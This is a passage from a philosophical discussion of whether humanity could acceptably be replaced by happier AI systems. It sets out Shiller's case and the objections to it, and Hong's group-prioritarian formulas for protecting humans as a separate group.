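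Shiller rules out force and suicide in his proposal, and he does not say that anyone should stop people from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is an obligation or only the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species.

He considers the objection that human imperfections give our lives depth. He replies that we could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections made their lives better, and that we are unlikely to have exactly the right ones ourselves. Another objection is that human beings add to the diversity of the world. He answers that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that small communities with a token number of people, much like the islands, would be enough in any case.

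The most doubtful step is the claim that we would lose little. Shiller asks only whether the last generations could live in comfort. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, as Frick believes, then its end is a further loss, however comfortable the last people are. Shiller regards our attachment to our species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. But he admits that he may have missed something valuable and irreplaceable in us, and that sceptics may read his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

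The size of this further loss depends partly on which account of groups is right. If AI systems could carry on humanity, someone who values humanity for its own sake could accept much of what Shiller proposes, since only the human species would end. If they could not, she would have to weigh the end of humanity against the better lives that followed it.

### Hong's protection for humanity

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, argues against replacing humans with AI while still holding that only well-being makes one outcome better than another. He supposes that the resources needed for one happy person could instead support ten AI systems, each with a hundred times that person's well-being. On most theories that rank outcomes only by well-being, swapping the person for the ten systems improves the world, because it raises both total and average well-being. This holds even if we give extra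 weight to those who are worse off. Each further swap is also an improvement, so on these theories the best world contains no human beings.

Hong's solution is to give priority to groups that are worse off. Let *x* be the percentage of resources that goes to human beings and *y* the percentage that goes to AI systems, which get a thousand times as much well-being from each unit. The value of the outcome is

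g(1000y) + g(x), where x + y = 100

The function g is concave, so extra well-being adds less value the more a group already has. If g is the square root, the best division has y = 1000x, so human beings get about 0.1% of the resources. If g is the logarithm, each group gets half.

The protection can be very slight. With the square root and Hong's figures, the best outcome has one human being for every ten thousand AI systems, or about a million people in a world of ten billion. Giving those people's resources to the AI systems would lower the value of the outcome by only about 0.05%. This is hard to distinguish from the token communities that Shiller would allow. But with the logarithm, value falls without limit as a group's well-being approaches zero, so no gain to the AI systems could make up for human extinction.

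Now suppose that the AI systems belong to humanity, and that we count everyone as one group. The value of the outcome becomes

g(1000y + x)

Since g always increases, this is greatest when 1000y + x is greatest, which requires y = 100 and x = 0. Human beings get nothing, whichever concave function we choose. Hong acknowledges that if we are all "one big happy family", his view becomes one of the standard theories that favour replacement. So a successful argument that AI systems had joined humanity could remove the protection that human beings had as a separate group.

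Hong can reply that people may belong to one humanity and still form different groups within it, as they do when we consider the effects of racial oppression. He thinks we should count human beings and AI systems as two groups even if they are equally well off. He compares human beings in such a world to the Cantonese-speaking minority in China, and suggests that human beings might need their own schools or planets. This would restore the protection, but only for a minority within humanity, not for humanity as a whole.

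He suggests that a division between groups is likely to matter if it helps explain large differences in well-being, and that we should also consult our judgements about who ought to get what. He does not offer a full theory of which groups count. These two criteria may be enough to separate today's human beings from highly efficient machines, but it is less clear where they would place people who had gradually replaced their bodies with machinery.

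Hong's account also requires groups to outlast their members. In one of his examples, two groups are equally well off now, but one oppressed the other in the past, and it seems better to transfer some well-being to the group that suffered. If the victims are all dead, the transfer makes sense only if their group still exists.

Whether humanity persists matters again when all its members are AI systems. Hong holds that we cannot compare outcomes that contain different groups. He says he can still call a future with only AI systems worse than one that also has human beings, because the human group already exists and so figures in every future open to us, including those in which it dies out. But if AI systems join that group before the last human being dies, the group does not die out. Hong can then object to the loss of the last human being only by treating human beings as a group of their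 own.
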